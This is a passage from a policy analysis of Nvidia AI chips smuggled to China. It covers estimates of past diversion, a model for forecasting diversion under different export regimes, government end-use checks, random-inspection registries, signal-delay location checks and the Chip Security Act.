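A fair summary is that about 600,000 H100e of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 200,000 to 1.9 million. That is about 3 percent of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by then, with an interval of 1 to 10 percent. The number should be quoted with its unit, date and interval. Fernholz's article says that Epoch AI estimates "about two million" smuggled chips, but Epoch AI's median is 466,000 and the top of its 90% interval is 1.1 million.

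A report should also name the input that contributes most to the uncertainty in each estimate. For the case-based estimate, this is the detection rate, which accounts for about 90 percent of the spread. If analysts could show that the rate was between 20 and 40 percent instead of between 10 and 80 percent, the case-based interval would shrink to roughly 330,000 to 870,000 H100e. For the seller-based estimate, the input is sales per vendor.

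Some of the missing information already exists. Nvidia could publish an inventory of Megaspeed's chips by model and location. The case-based median would fall to about 390,000 H100e if the inventory showed that none of the chips had gone to China, and rise to about 710,000 if it showed that all 50,000 had. SemiAnalysis could say what its 1.5-gigawatt figure measures and how many of the chips arrived in 2026. The Commerce Department could release its own estimate, if it has one, and explain the method.

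Until then, agreement between the published studies only weakly confirms their estimates, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both build on CNAS's work and both rely on the Supermicro indictment and the same Financial Times report. Grunewald, Fist and Aqib Zakaria, who made ChinaTalk's estimate, also gave Epoch AI feedback.

Averaging two equally uncertain estimates reduces the uncertainty by 29 percent if their errors are independent, but by only 5 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. SemiAnalysis's model is probably the most independent of the four, because it starts from the production and destinations of chips. It also has the highest total and the fewest published details.

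## Forecasting diversion under a given set of safeguards

Estimates of past diversion cover chips sold under many different safeguards, so a government planning a new regime can't simply reuse them. It can instead follow the chips from order to arrival and multiply four shares:

**diversion rate ≈ share of chips ordered by would-be diverters × chance that they pass screening × share of their chips that they send on × chance that the shipments get through**

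In an invented example, customers order a million chips, and would-be diverters place 5 percent of those orders, or 50,000 chips. Half of the diverters' orders pass screening, so they receive 25,000 chips. They send on 70 percent of those, or 17,500, and 90 percent of the chips they send, or 15,750, arrive. That is about 1.6 percent of all the chips ordered, which is the product of the four rates.

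The formula divides by chips ordered, while a regime's diversion rate divides by chips sold. The difference between the two rates is negligible here because sellers refuse only 25,000 of the million chips ordered. It grows when diverters place a large share of the orders. If they placed half of them and screening stopped nine in ten of the diverters' orders, the diverted chips would be about 3 percent of orders but nearly 6 percent of sales.

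### Varying the inputs

Halving any of the four inputs halves the result, but some are far more uncertain than others. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest of the example fixed.

| Input | Range | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share ordered by would-be diverters | 1–20% | 0.3–6.3% |
| Chance of passing screening | 10–90% | 0.3–2.8% |
| Share sent on | 40–99% | 0.9–2.2% |
| Chance that shipments get through | 88–99.9% | 1.5–1.7% |

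The last two ranges come from Grunewald and Aird's 2023 model. The first two are assumptions, because nobody has measured either input for AI chips.

Past estimates suggest that 5 percent is too low for the share of orders that diverters place, at least among smaller buyers. Diverted chips made up roughly 13 percent of sales to buyers other than the American giants and recorded Chinese customers. With the example's last two inputs, diverters would have to place over a fifth of orders to reach that share even if screening stopped only one in ten of their orders, and about a third if it stopped half.

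Screening is also less effective when smugglers can try several sellers, and Grunewald and Aird expected them to keep looking for distributors with weak screening. If each seller accepts a front half the time, independently of the others, a front that tries three sellers succeeds 87.5 percent of the time. This raises the rate in the example from 1.6 to 2.8 percent. The real increase is probably smaller, because an unconvincing cover story would fail with several sellers. Sellers could reduce it further by reporting suspicious customers, but Grunewald and Aird did not expect distributors to alert BIS routinely.

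A smuggled shipment's chance of getting through depends on whether investigators are already watching. Grunewald and Aird assumed that only about 2 percent of chips would be lost in transit to inspections, damage or theft. They cited a rule of thumb that inspectors open about one shipping container in ten, and doubted that officials could tell controlled chips from others. But in the Hao Global case, where investigators were already watching the smugglers, less than 40 percent of the goods by value got out. An average success rate of 90 percent would be consistent with investigators watching about one shipment in eight.

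### How much a front moves before it is caught

The formula gives a rate but doesn't show how many chips one undetected front can divert. Suppose a front diverts 10,000 chips a year and has a 25 percent chance each year of an exposure that ends its purchases. It lasts four years on average (1 ÷ 0.25) and diverts about 40,000 chips. But one such front in four is stopped within the first year, and one in ten lasts more than eight years and diverts over 80,000 chips.

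Allowing for the chance of exposure, the front would be expected to divert about 27,000 chips over its first four years if it bought at a constant pace, and about 81,000 if it doubled its purchases every year.

In this calculation, exposure has to mean the end of sales, which can come long after the first suspicion. Grunewald and Aird thought it 70 percent likely that BIS would suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of it exceeding 25,000 chips a year. That may have been about right, but suspicion did not stop the trade. Jensen Huang testified that he learned of a federal investigation into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). Nvidia kept selling to the company until mid-2025.

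The Supermicro scheme allegedly ran for almost two and a half years before prosecutors brought charges. Fronts probably last longer than known cases suggest, since the longest-running ones may still be operating. An export enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that a cloud company acting as a front could go unnoticed for years.

The effect of exposing a front also depends on how long smugglers take to replace it. They can set up a new shell company in days. Even if it took them three months to replace a front and win over new suppliers, doubling the yearly chance of exposure from 25 to 50 percent would reduce the long-run flow of diverted chips by only about 6 percent. A cloud company with a real data centre is harder to replace. If that took 18 months, the same doubling would cut the flow by about 21 percent. Faster investigations are therefore more effective against large cloud fronts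 than against small shell companies. Against shell companies, better screening at the point of sale would probably reduce diversion more than faster investigations.

### How audits and inspections have performed

In the Supermicro case, insiders allegedly helped defeat the audits with dummy servers. GZERO Media reports that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

A forecast has to allow for one corrupt employee defeating several checks at once. Suppose a regime has three checks, each of which misses half of all diverters. If the checks fail independently, 12.5 percent of diverters get past all three. But if one diverter in ten has an insider who can defeat every check, the share rises to about 21 percent. Adding a fourth check with the same miss rate would lower the share to about 16 percent if the insider can defeat that check too, or to about 11 percent if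 it is run by someone the insider can't influence.

Megaspeed passed the screening for Nvidia's cloud partner programme, and the warnings that ended its purchases came later, from BIS and Nvidia's site visits. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia stopped selling to it after the Commerce Department questioned whether a Megaspeed executive had broken export rules. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* adds that Nvidia suspended shipments because Megaspeed had not let it open certain boxes at a site in Malaysia. BIS also checked on site in June 2025 with help from Singaporean authorities, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

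Those visits led to action but did not establish whether Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia still says it has found no proof of this. A blocked inspection is a good reason to stop selling, but an analyst can't tell from it how many chips were diverted.

### Are server racks too large to smuggle?

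Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that the newest machines would be hard to smuggle because of their size. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that he once pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly 1.8 metric tons and does not fit in a pocket or backpack. If size were a serious obstacle, smuggling attempts would succeed much less often with Blackwell racks than with older servers, and the diversion rate would fall as buyers moved to the new machines.

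The evidence suggests that the size and weight of servers do little to prevent smuggling. The group charged in Taiwan allegedly used forklifts and shipping containers to move 74 servers to China, and reporters traced a complete Blackwell rack to a data centre in Shanghai. Grunewald and Aird calculated that a single Airbus A380 could carry about 550 eight-chip H100 servers by weight, or 4,400 chips. Customs officers see large, heavy pallets every day, so to detect smuggled servers they would have to open the crate and recognise what was in it.

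Large machines are somewhat harder to divert because moving them takes equipment and more people, any of whom might talk, and because they need a data centre with enough power and cooling at the destination. These difficulties are reasons to expect fewer amateurs in the trade, but only weak reasons to put the chance of arrival far below 90 percent.

### What government end-use checks can tell a forecaster

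In an end-use check, officials visit a foreign buyer before or after shipment to confirm that the buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be. Officials have carried out thousands of these checks, which seem like an obvious source for the missing inputs.

The best recent figures on the results of BIS's checks concern Russia and Belarus rather than AI chips. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. An unverified rating means the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the buyer refused to cooperate or the officer could not find the business.

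The failure rate is 5.6 percent if only unfavourable results count, and almost 20 percent if unverified ones count as well. The rate also varies by year, with unfavourable results in 2 of 174 checks in 2022 and 36 of 502 in 2023. Diversion may have grown, or BIS may have got better at choosing whom to visit.

The State Department runs a similar programme, Blue Lantern, for defence exports. It closed more than 350 cases in fiscal 2025 and found 27 percent of them unfavourable, down from over a third in fiscal 2024, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The regional figures changed even more. In a year, the unfavourable share rose from about 17 to 50 percent in South and Central Asia and fell from 40 to 10 percent in sub-Saharan Africa.

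Few of those results amount to proof of diversion. These were the leading causes in 2025:

| Cause of the unfavourable finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 55 |
| Derogatory information or an unreliable foreign party | 29 |
| Unable to confirm the order or receipt of the goods | 20 |
| Unable to confirm that the foreign party exists | 9 |
| No secure storage | 5 |

Officials could not confirm an order or delivery in 20 cases, about 6 percent of the total. These cases come closest to showing missing goods, but they may include checks made before anything had shipped.

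Neither programme gives a diversion rate for all exports, because officials choose the riskiest ones to check. According to Mark Jensen's article on the legal site JD Supra, the State Department stresses that Blue Lantern checks are not random. The National Law Review reports that the fiscal 2020 checks focused on unfamiliar foreign parties, sensitive technology and unusual shipping patterns.

The bias can be large. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 shipments look suspicious, and that 30 percent of those are diverted, compared with 1 percent of the other 950. The true diversion rate is about 2.5 percent, but an agency that checks only the suspicious shipments will find a rate of 30 percent. Poor targeting or well-prepared front companies could instead make the estimate too low. BIS notifies foreign governments or companies before it visits, which gives a front company time to install dummy servers.

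BIS doesn't record how likely each shipment was to be chosen for a check, so analysts can't use those probabilities to correct for the targeting. The Inspector General found that specialists used different methods, with one reviewing transactions from the past 12 months and another going back five years, and kept no records of the analysis behind their choices. BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items each year. The ratings are also questionable, because the official system lacked supporting documents for 111 of the 157 checks that the auditors examined.

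The newest data are no better for forecasting diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 reports 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after shipment, but its enforcement summary omits how many were favourable.

The figures show that inconclusive checks are common, so a forecasting model that allows only for "caught" and "cleared" is too simple. They also show that a failed check may not end a front company's purchases, so the yearly chance of inspection is not the same as the yearly chance of exposure. BIS opened no investigative lead for 7 of the 38 unfavourable results, and in one case it took 706 days to add a party whose check came back unverified to its watch list.

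### Comparing five kinds of regime

The inputs in the next table are illustrative guesses, not estimates for any particular country. The table shows how much difference the regime could make, with rates given as shares of chips sold.

| Regime | Ordered by diverters | Pass screening | Sent on | Get through | Diversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence-free sale, smaller buyers | 20% | 90% | 70% | 90% | 12% |
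| Resale on an end-user certificate | 20% | 75% | 70% | 90% | 10% |
| Case-by-case licence with security conditions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% | 1.5% |
| Pre-approved data centre | 3% | 30% | 50% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Data centre run by a large US cloud company | 0.1% | 100% | 10% | 90% | 0.01% |

**Licence-free sale** has the most evidence, and nearly all of it is unfavourable. The two largest alleged schemes involved buyers in Singapore and Thailand, where most companies needed no licence at the time. The inputs in this row are chosen to give a result close to the earlier 13 percent, so the match does not confirm them.

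A diversion rate for a single country can mislead because chips billed there may be used elsewhere. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there, according to HeadTopics. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most chips sold through Singapore go straight to other countries. Dividing by the chips billed to Singapore would therefore produce a rate that mostly describes buyers in other countries.

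**End-user certificates** probably add little on their own. A smuggler willing to break export law will also sign a false certificate, and Nvidia already asks buyers of its high-end servers for a certificate. They still help somewhat by giving inspectors an address to visit and prosecutors a false statement to charge. No public data compare diversion with and without certificates, so the drop from 90 to 75 percent in the table is a guess.

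The AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect, would have relied on a similar declaration for small orders. Buyers in most countries could have received roughly 1,700 H100e without a licence by certifying that they were within their limit. In *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Lin and Harithas point out that a company that had used up its quota could buy through another company that had not. An exposure cap on each buyer therefore works only if new buyers are hard to create, since six front companies would have been enough to obtain 10,000 H100e.

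**Case-by-case licences** let officials refuse doubtful buyers and attach conditions to other buyers' licences. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, recommended that buyers for large data centres in the Gulf cut ownership ties to China, report regularly where their chips are, and obtain American approval before transferring any. They argue that the strongest tool is the threat to refuse future licences, since AI chips need replacing after three to five years. That threat should deter a company that plans to stay in business, but it has little effect on a shell company set up for a single order.

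There are no published outcomes for AI chips sold under such licences, and the older evidence on other goods is discouraging. *Export Controls*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), examined licences for sensitive exports to countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. Almost all carried conditions, but the Commerce Department completed post-shipment checks on only about 6 percent. During those checks, officials often did not check compliance with the conditions, and some buyers may not have known the conditions.

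The table's 1.5 percent should not be applied to the H200s that the United States now licenses for China. Those chips do not have to be smuggled in, and BIS can do little to investigate once they arrive. An approved buyer could pass them to a forbidden one in the same city, and the chance of success would be close to 100 percent. Nobody outside China can say much about the other inputs to the estimate.

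**Pre-approved data centres** are screened up front. Under the Validated End-User (VEU) programme, an approved recipient can import certain controlled goods without a separate BIS licence, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The November 2026 rule abolished BIS's version for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same rule keeps an exception for pre-approved entities in the United Arab Emirates.

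Neither BIS nor the main studies of smuggling give a diversion rate for approved data centres. Removals from the VEU list can't be used to estimate one either. BIS took three facilities in China off the list at the end of 2025, but it describes this as closing a loophole for chip-making equipment, not as a response to diversion.

An average rate also describes this regime poorly, because the risk is concentrated in a few large sites. If ten approved data centres hold 50,000 chips each, and each has a 2 percent chance of diverting half its stock, the expected diversion rate is 1 percent. But there is an 82 percent chance that nothing is diverted, and otherwise at least 25,000 chips disappear. Once officials have approved a site, its later orders pass almost automatically, so repeat inspections matter more here than when each shipment needs its own licence.

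**Large US cloud companies** have the best record. None of the five biggest appears as an alleged diverter in Epoch AI's list, although together they own about 14 million H100e. Losing 1 percent of that would be about the size of the whole Supermicro case and hard to hide from the company's own accounts. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also favour American operators because the US government has more ways to hold them to account. They caution that these companies have limited knowledge of what their customers do with the chips, but this is a risk of misuse through remote access rather than diversion.

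The good record belongs to a few very large companies and does not extend to all American ones. Hao Global, for example, was a Texas company. The November 2026 rule exempts recipients with a US headquarters or parent from the new country licences if they meet reporting requirements, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. A forecast for this exempt group should therefore treat small American buyers separately from Amazon or Microsoft.

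Only the top and bottom rows of the table are based on real data. The ranking seems reasonable, since each step down the table brings closer scrutiny or a buyer with more to lose. The gaps between the three middle rows are largely guesswork.

### When smugglers move to a weaker regime

A forecast for one regime can be right while total diversion hardly changes, because smugglers can take their orders elsewhere, which is called displacement. Suppose two groups of countries each buy 500,000 chips a year. Smugglers divert 3 percent from the first group and 1 percent from the second, or 20,000 chips in all. New licences then cut the first group's rate to 0.5 percent, so smugglers divert 12,500 fewer chips a year from that group.

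If the smugglers replace 80 percent of that loss by buying in the second group, that group's diversion rate rises to about 3 percent, and total diversion falls only from 20,000 to 17,500 chips. The regulator would see diversion fall by five sixths in the countries where it had tightened safeguards, but China would receive only one eighth fewer chips.

**net reduction = reduction under the tightened regime × (1 − share displaced)**

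Nobody has measured the share displaced for AI chips. Grunewald and Aird expected it to be high for small front companies, which could expand into other countries if the United States restricted one country. They listed ten likely transit countries, including India, the Philippines, Taiwan and Vietnam. A cloud company that has built or rented a data centre in Malaysia would find it much harder to move. Displacement is therefore probably greater on the front-company route, where closing down individual buyers also achieves least.

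Recent rules give smugglers reasons to move their routes to other countries. Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for American AI chips that leave or pass through the country (The Decoder, *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*). The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries, described in the rule as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (The Vanguard USA). India, Japan and Taiwan are not among the five, although chips have reached China through all three.

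It is too early to see the effect. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia has also told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Diversion from those countries could therefore fall simply because fewer machines arrive. A better test would be to track orders from new or little-known buyers in neighbouring countries over the next year. If those orders rise by about as much as suspicious orders fall in the five countries, most of the trade has probably moved there.

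The rule lets BIS add more destinations, according to The National Law Review. But smugglers can set up a new front company in days, faster than BIS can add a destination. To predict what a stricter regime will achieve, a government therefore has to forecast the diversion rate everywhere smugglers could go next and add up the diverted chips.

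## Measuring diversion by random inspection and location checks

Indictments, advertisements and customs gaps allow only indirect estimates of diversion. A government could instead measure the rate by picking exported chips at random and checking whether they are where they should be. BIS would need a list of chips to pick from, which it does not have. It holds licence applications and export filings, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that these show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, not how many are on site today.

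### A registry and a random sample

In October 2023 CNAS proposed a chip registry, a central record of who owns each exported chip. Owners would have to report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. Every two weeks BIS would pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to produce those chips at short notice.

Having owners mail their chips to the nearest US commercial office would be cheaper for BIS than sending inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring a well-known courier and a deadline of 24 to 48 hours, so that a chip in China would be unlikely to get back in time. Smugglers can't prepare for the request because nobody knows in advance which chips BIS will ask for.

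The number of chips to check follows from a short calculation. Suppose that N chips out of a stock of S have gone to forbidden users. A randomly drawn chip has a chance of N/S of being one of them, and a chance of 1 − N/S of being in place. The chance that n draws in a row all find chips in place is (1 − N/S)ⁿ. To be confident at level p of catching at least one diverted chip, BIS needs that chance to be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms gives CNAS's formula:

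**n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)**

CNAS used a stock of 1 million chips and wanted 90 percent confidence of noticing if 10,000 had gone, roughly enough for a large training cluster. That takes 229 checks. The global stock has grown a great deal since 2023, and the sample has to grow with it if the threshold stays at 10,000 chips:

| Stock | Diverted chips to catch | Share of stock | Checks for 90% confidence |
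|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1% | 229 |
| 20 million | 10,000 | 0.05% | about 4,600 |
| 20 million | 200,000 | 1% | 229 |

The sample size depends on the share of chips diverted, not on the size of the stock. CNAS wanted to detect large-scale smuggling within any six-month period, so the yearly number of checks doubles, to about 460 for the smaller stock and 9,200 for the larger one.

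Measuring a rate of a few percent takes far fewer checks than ruling out a very small rate. If 3 percent of registered chips had been diverted, 100 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. With 1,000 checks, BIS would expect to find about 30 diverted chips, which would put the rate between roughly 2 and 4 percent. The indirect estimates support a much wider range, from 1 to 10 percent.

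### What a clean sample proves

Suppose BIS checks 500 randomly chosen chips and finds all of them in place. The diversion rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of 500 clean checks is (1 − r)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when r is about 0.6 percent. BIS could therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.6 percent. When every check is clean, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks.

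In a stock of 1 million chips, 0.6 percent is 6,000, but in a stock of 20 million it is 120,000, more than Epoch AI attributes to the whole Supermicro case. A clean sample that would have been reassuring in 2023 could therefore miss a very large smuggling operation today.

### Where the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that an inspector always recognises a diverted chip. But smugglers can move a serial number from one chip to another or submit a replica, much as the Supermicro defendants allegedly fooled auditors with dummy servers. If inspectors detect only half of these deceptions, the effective N/S halves and the number of checks needed rises from 229 to 459. The upper limit from 500 clean checks also doubles, to 1.2 percent. If inspectors detect none of them, no number of checks will reveal the diversion. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using serial numbers only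 as a first screen, then confirming a chip's identity by switching it on and testing the cryptographic key inside it.

Diverted chips also tend to come from a few sites. This makes inspectors much less likely to find diversion if they save on travel by checking many chips per visit, though not if BIS draws each chip separately. Suppose 1 million chips are spread evenly over 500 data centres, five of which have sent all their chips to China. That is 10,000 chips, the number in CNAS's example. If inspectors visit 23 random data centres and check ten chips at each, they make 230 checks but have only a 21 percent chance of visiting any of the five. Mail-in checks avoid the problem because asking 230 owners for one chip each costs no more than asking 23 owners for ten.

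Some owners will not answer, perhaps because they sold the chip to China, scrapped it without telling anyone, or missed the letter. CNAS proposes following up with investigations or visits. Until those are finished, the chips have to stay in the results as unresolved. Smugglers are the owners least likely to reply, so if BIS sent 500 requests, dropped the ten that went unanswered and reported 490 clean checks, it could be excluding every diverted chip in the sample.

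Finally, the sample covers only chips in the registry. A registry that began with exports in 2027 would miss the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already moved. It would miss fewer new chips if manufacturers supplied the serial numbers than if buyers had to register themselves. CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer while that part of the market stays small, but smugglers could split their orders to qualify.

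BIS could check risky buyers more often, as CNAS also proposed, and still estimate the overall rate, provided it records how likely each chip was to be picked. Suppose it checks 500 of 100,000 chips held by little-known resellers and finds 25 missing, then checks 100 of 900,000 chips held by large cloud companies and finds none missing. Pooling the two samples gives 25 missing out of 600, or 4.2 percent. But the resellers hold only a tenth of all the chips, so the best estimate is 5 percent of their 100,000, which is 5,000 chips, or 0.5 percent of the total. BIS's existing end-use checks lack a record of how likely each chip was to be picked.

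### What the programme would cost

In 2023 CNAS estimated that a pilot would cost under $1 million, and a full programme about $10.9 million a year with 500 checks or $11.8 million with 5,000. Most of the full programme's cost is for 33 staff, three at a central office and one at each of 30 offices abroad. Each additional check costs only about $200. At that rate, the programme would cost nearly $17 million a year with 30,000 checks, the most it was designed to handle.

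Data centres would have to take working chips out of service, but they already remove chips that fail. In a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s cited by Avellar and Grunewald, operators replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips a year, or nine in every 2,000. CNAS's programme would remove about one more in every 2,000. CNAS had assumed a failure rate of around 5 percent, so the relative burden is larger than it expected, but still small.

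Nearly three years after CNAS's proposal, Avellar and Grunewald still recommended that BIS set up a registry. They suggested starting the return requests in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. That would make the programme cheaper, but it would give a diversion rate for those countries, not for all exports.

### Checking location by signal delay

Random inspection covers a small sample. A location check over the network could cover every chip that is switched on, and repeat the check every day. GPS is a poor way to do this, because its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

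1. A landmark server, which is a trusted machine at a known location, sends the chip a random number, called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and notes how long the reply took.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance:

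**maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2**

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is therefore at most about 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip over fibre between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds, compared with one or two for a chip just across the strait in Johor. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around the server, so using several servers narrows its location to the area where the circles overlap.

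A quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is only weak evidence that it is far away, because congestion and roundabout routes add delay and a data centre can add more on purpose. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls such timing one-sided evidence for this reason. Timing is therefore useful to an export official mainly for confirming that a chip is close to an approved landmark.

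The same study tested the idea on rented chips, identifying each one by its physical quirks because the rented hardware gave no access to a built-in key. The method could place a B200 within 79 kilometres of a landmark and a V100, an older Nvidia chip, within 298 kilometres, because the V100's nearest landmark was farther away. Either distance is small enough to tell Johor from Shenzhen. But a circle of 298 kilometres around Hanoi would include part of southern China, so countries on China's border would need more landmarks.

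Researchers have also built a basic version for the H100 that uses the chip's own key and, according to Transformer, ordinary rented Google servers as landmarks. Neither test shows how well the method would work against a smuggler with money and engineers.

Such a smuggler has several options:

- **Steal the key.** Someone who extracts a chip's key could run it on a computer in Malaysia while the chip works in China. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal, argues that this would be very hard to do for thousands of chips, because each has its own key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends stronger physical protection for the keys, which would require new hardware.
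- **Take over a landmark.** A hacked server could report false times.
- **Use a faster line.** If the server assumes typical internet speeds to get a tighter estimate, a chip on an unusually fast private fibre link will appear closer than it is. The server can prevent this by assuming the fastest speed physically possible, at the cost of larger circles.
- **Unplug the chip.** This is the easiest option. A chip in a crate can't answer, so the method reveals nothing about chips in transit or storage.

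Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer's figures suggest that the landmark estimate covers 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 paper that set out the idea, put the total at less than $1 million for several years, which can't include a dedicated network of this size.

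Avellar and Grunewald include location checks among methods that could be in place in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years. The shorter estimate looks more plausible now that Nvidia has released a tool that reports where its chips are.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia unveiled the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. According to Nvidia (2026), the customer installs a small open-source program on each server, and the program sends data about the chips' health, use and configuration to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia sells the tool mainly as a way to keep large fleets working. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede* (2026) reports that Nvidia told Reuters the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not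 say whether it would help against smuggling.

A voluntary tool does little to stop smugglers, who can decline to install it. In November 2026 Nvidia made enrolment a condition for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it announced that it would also require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Nvidia also promised to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

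Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is less than 1 percent of the tens of millions of chips that Nvidia says are in service in approved countries. Most of the owners presumably joined by choice, so even finding no diversion among these chips would reveal very little about the diversion rate elsewhere.

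The new requirement should cover more of the risky buyers. It is suited to catching diversion through cloud companies but seems to miss front companies that never claim to run a cloud. It is also weaker for older chips, because the tool works with the generation that includes the H100 and H200 but cryptographically confirms a chip's identity only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will verify locations during audits. It also has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

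### Counting chips that go silent

In any large fleet, some chips will fail to respond to a location check because they have broken down, are in storage, have lost their network connection or are waiting for a software update. At the replacement rate in the study of A100s and H100s, about 4,500 chips in every million would stop responding each year for ordinary reasons. Counting all of them as diverted would produce a false alarm every year, but ignoring them would let a smuggler avoid detection by disconnecting the chips.

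A better approach is to report a range first and then narrow it with inspections. Suppose 970,000 of a million registered chips send replies showing that they are in approved places, and 30,000 don't reply. If the replies are genuine, the diversion rate is between zero and 3 percent. BIS then picks 300 of the unresponsive chips at random and asks to see them. The owners account for 285, either by producing the chips or by showing convincing records that they scrapped them, but cannot account for the other 15. That is 5 percent of the sample, which suggests that about 1,500 of the 30,000 chips are missing, or 0.15 percent of all registered chips. Allowing for sampling error, the number missing is between about 800 and 2,400.

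With 300 inspections, the top of the range falls from 3 percent to about a quarter of one percent. Inspecting 300 chips from the whole stock would have been much less informative, because on average fewer than one would have been missing. It is still necessary to inspect a small random sample of the chips that do answer location checks to find out whether anyone is faking replies.

Even the 15 missing chips are not proof of diversion, because owners lose track of equipment. The pattern of failures can help identify diversion, since ordinary failures should be scattered across buyers and dates. A visit is urgent if 2,000 chips from one buyer all stop responding in the same week or never come online after delivery. A registry would need to record when each batch should start responding, or chips that never came online would go unnoticed.

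### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Its House sponsor then offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether they have gone to a forbidden country.

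The June text of the bill accepts methods other than tracking, although the bill's supporters often describe it as a tracking law. Commerce could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic statements by a US-headquartered or otherwise reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, signal-delay checks, or any other method it thinks gives significant confidence. It could set different requirements for different regions and buyers.

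Whether the Act would yield an estimate of the diversion rate depends on choices it leaves to Commerce. The department may, but need not, record each chip's location and user, which would amount to a registry. The audits must be periodic, not random. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Announced visits to sites that officials pick by judgement would also have the same statistical weakness as today's end-use checks. Under the committee's March version, which Rehman quotes, the final rule would require companies to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. The June text only allows this requirement. Without those reports, BIS would not know how many chips had failed the check.

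The expected budget is also too small for a large inspection programme. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees and spend $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly on writing rules, processing licences and preparing reports. CNAS's programme would need 33 staff and about $11 million a year. Unless Congress provides more money, companies or outside auditors would have to do most of the checking.

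In early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the final defence bill, and on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported. Her sources said the text had changed very little. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for more than half a century.

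### Chipmakers' objections

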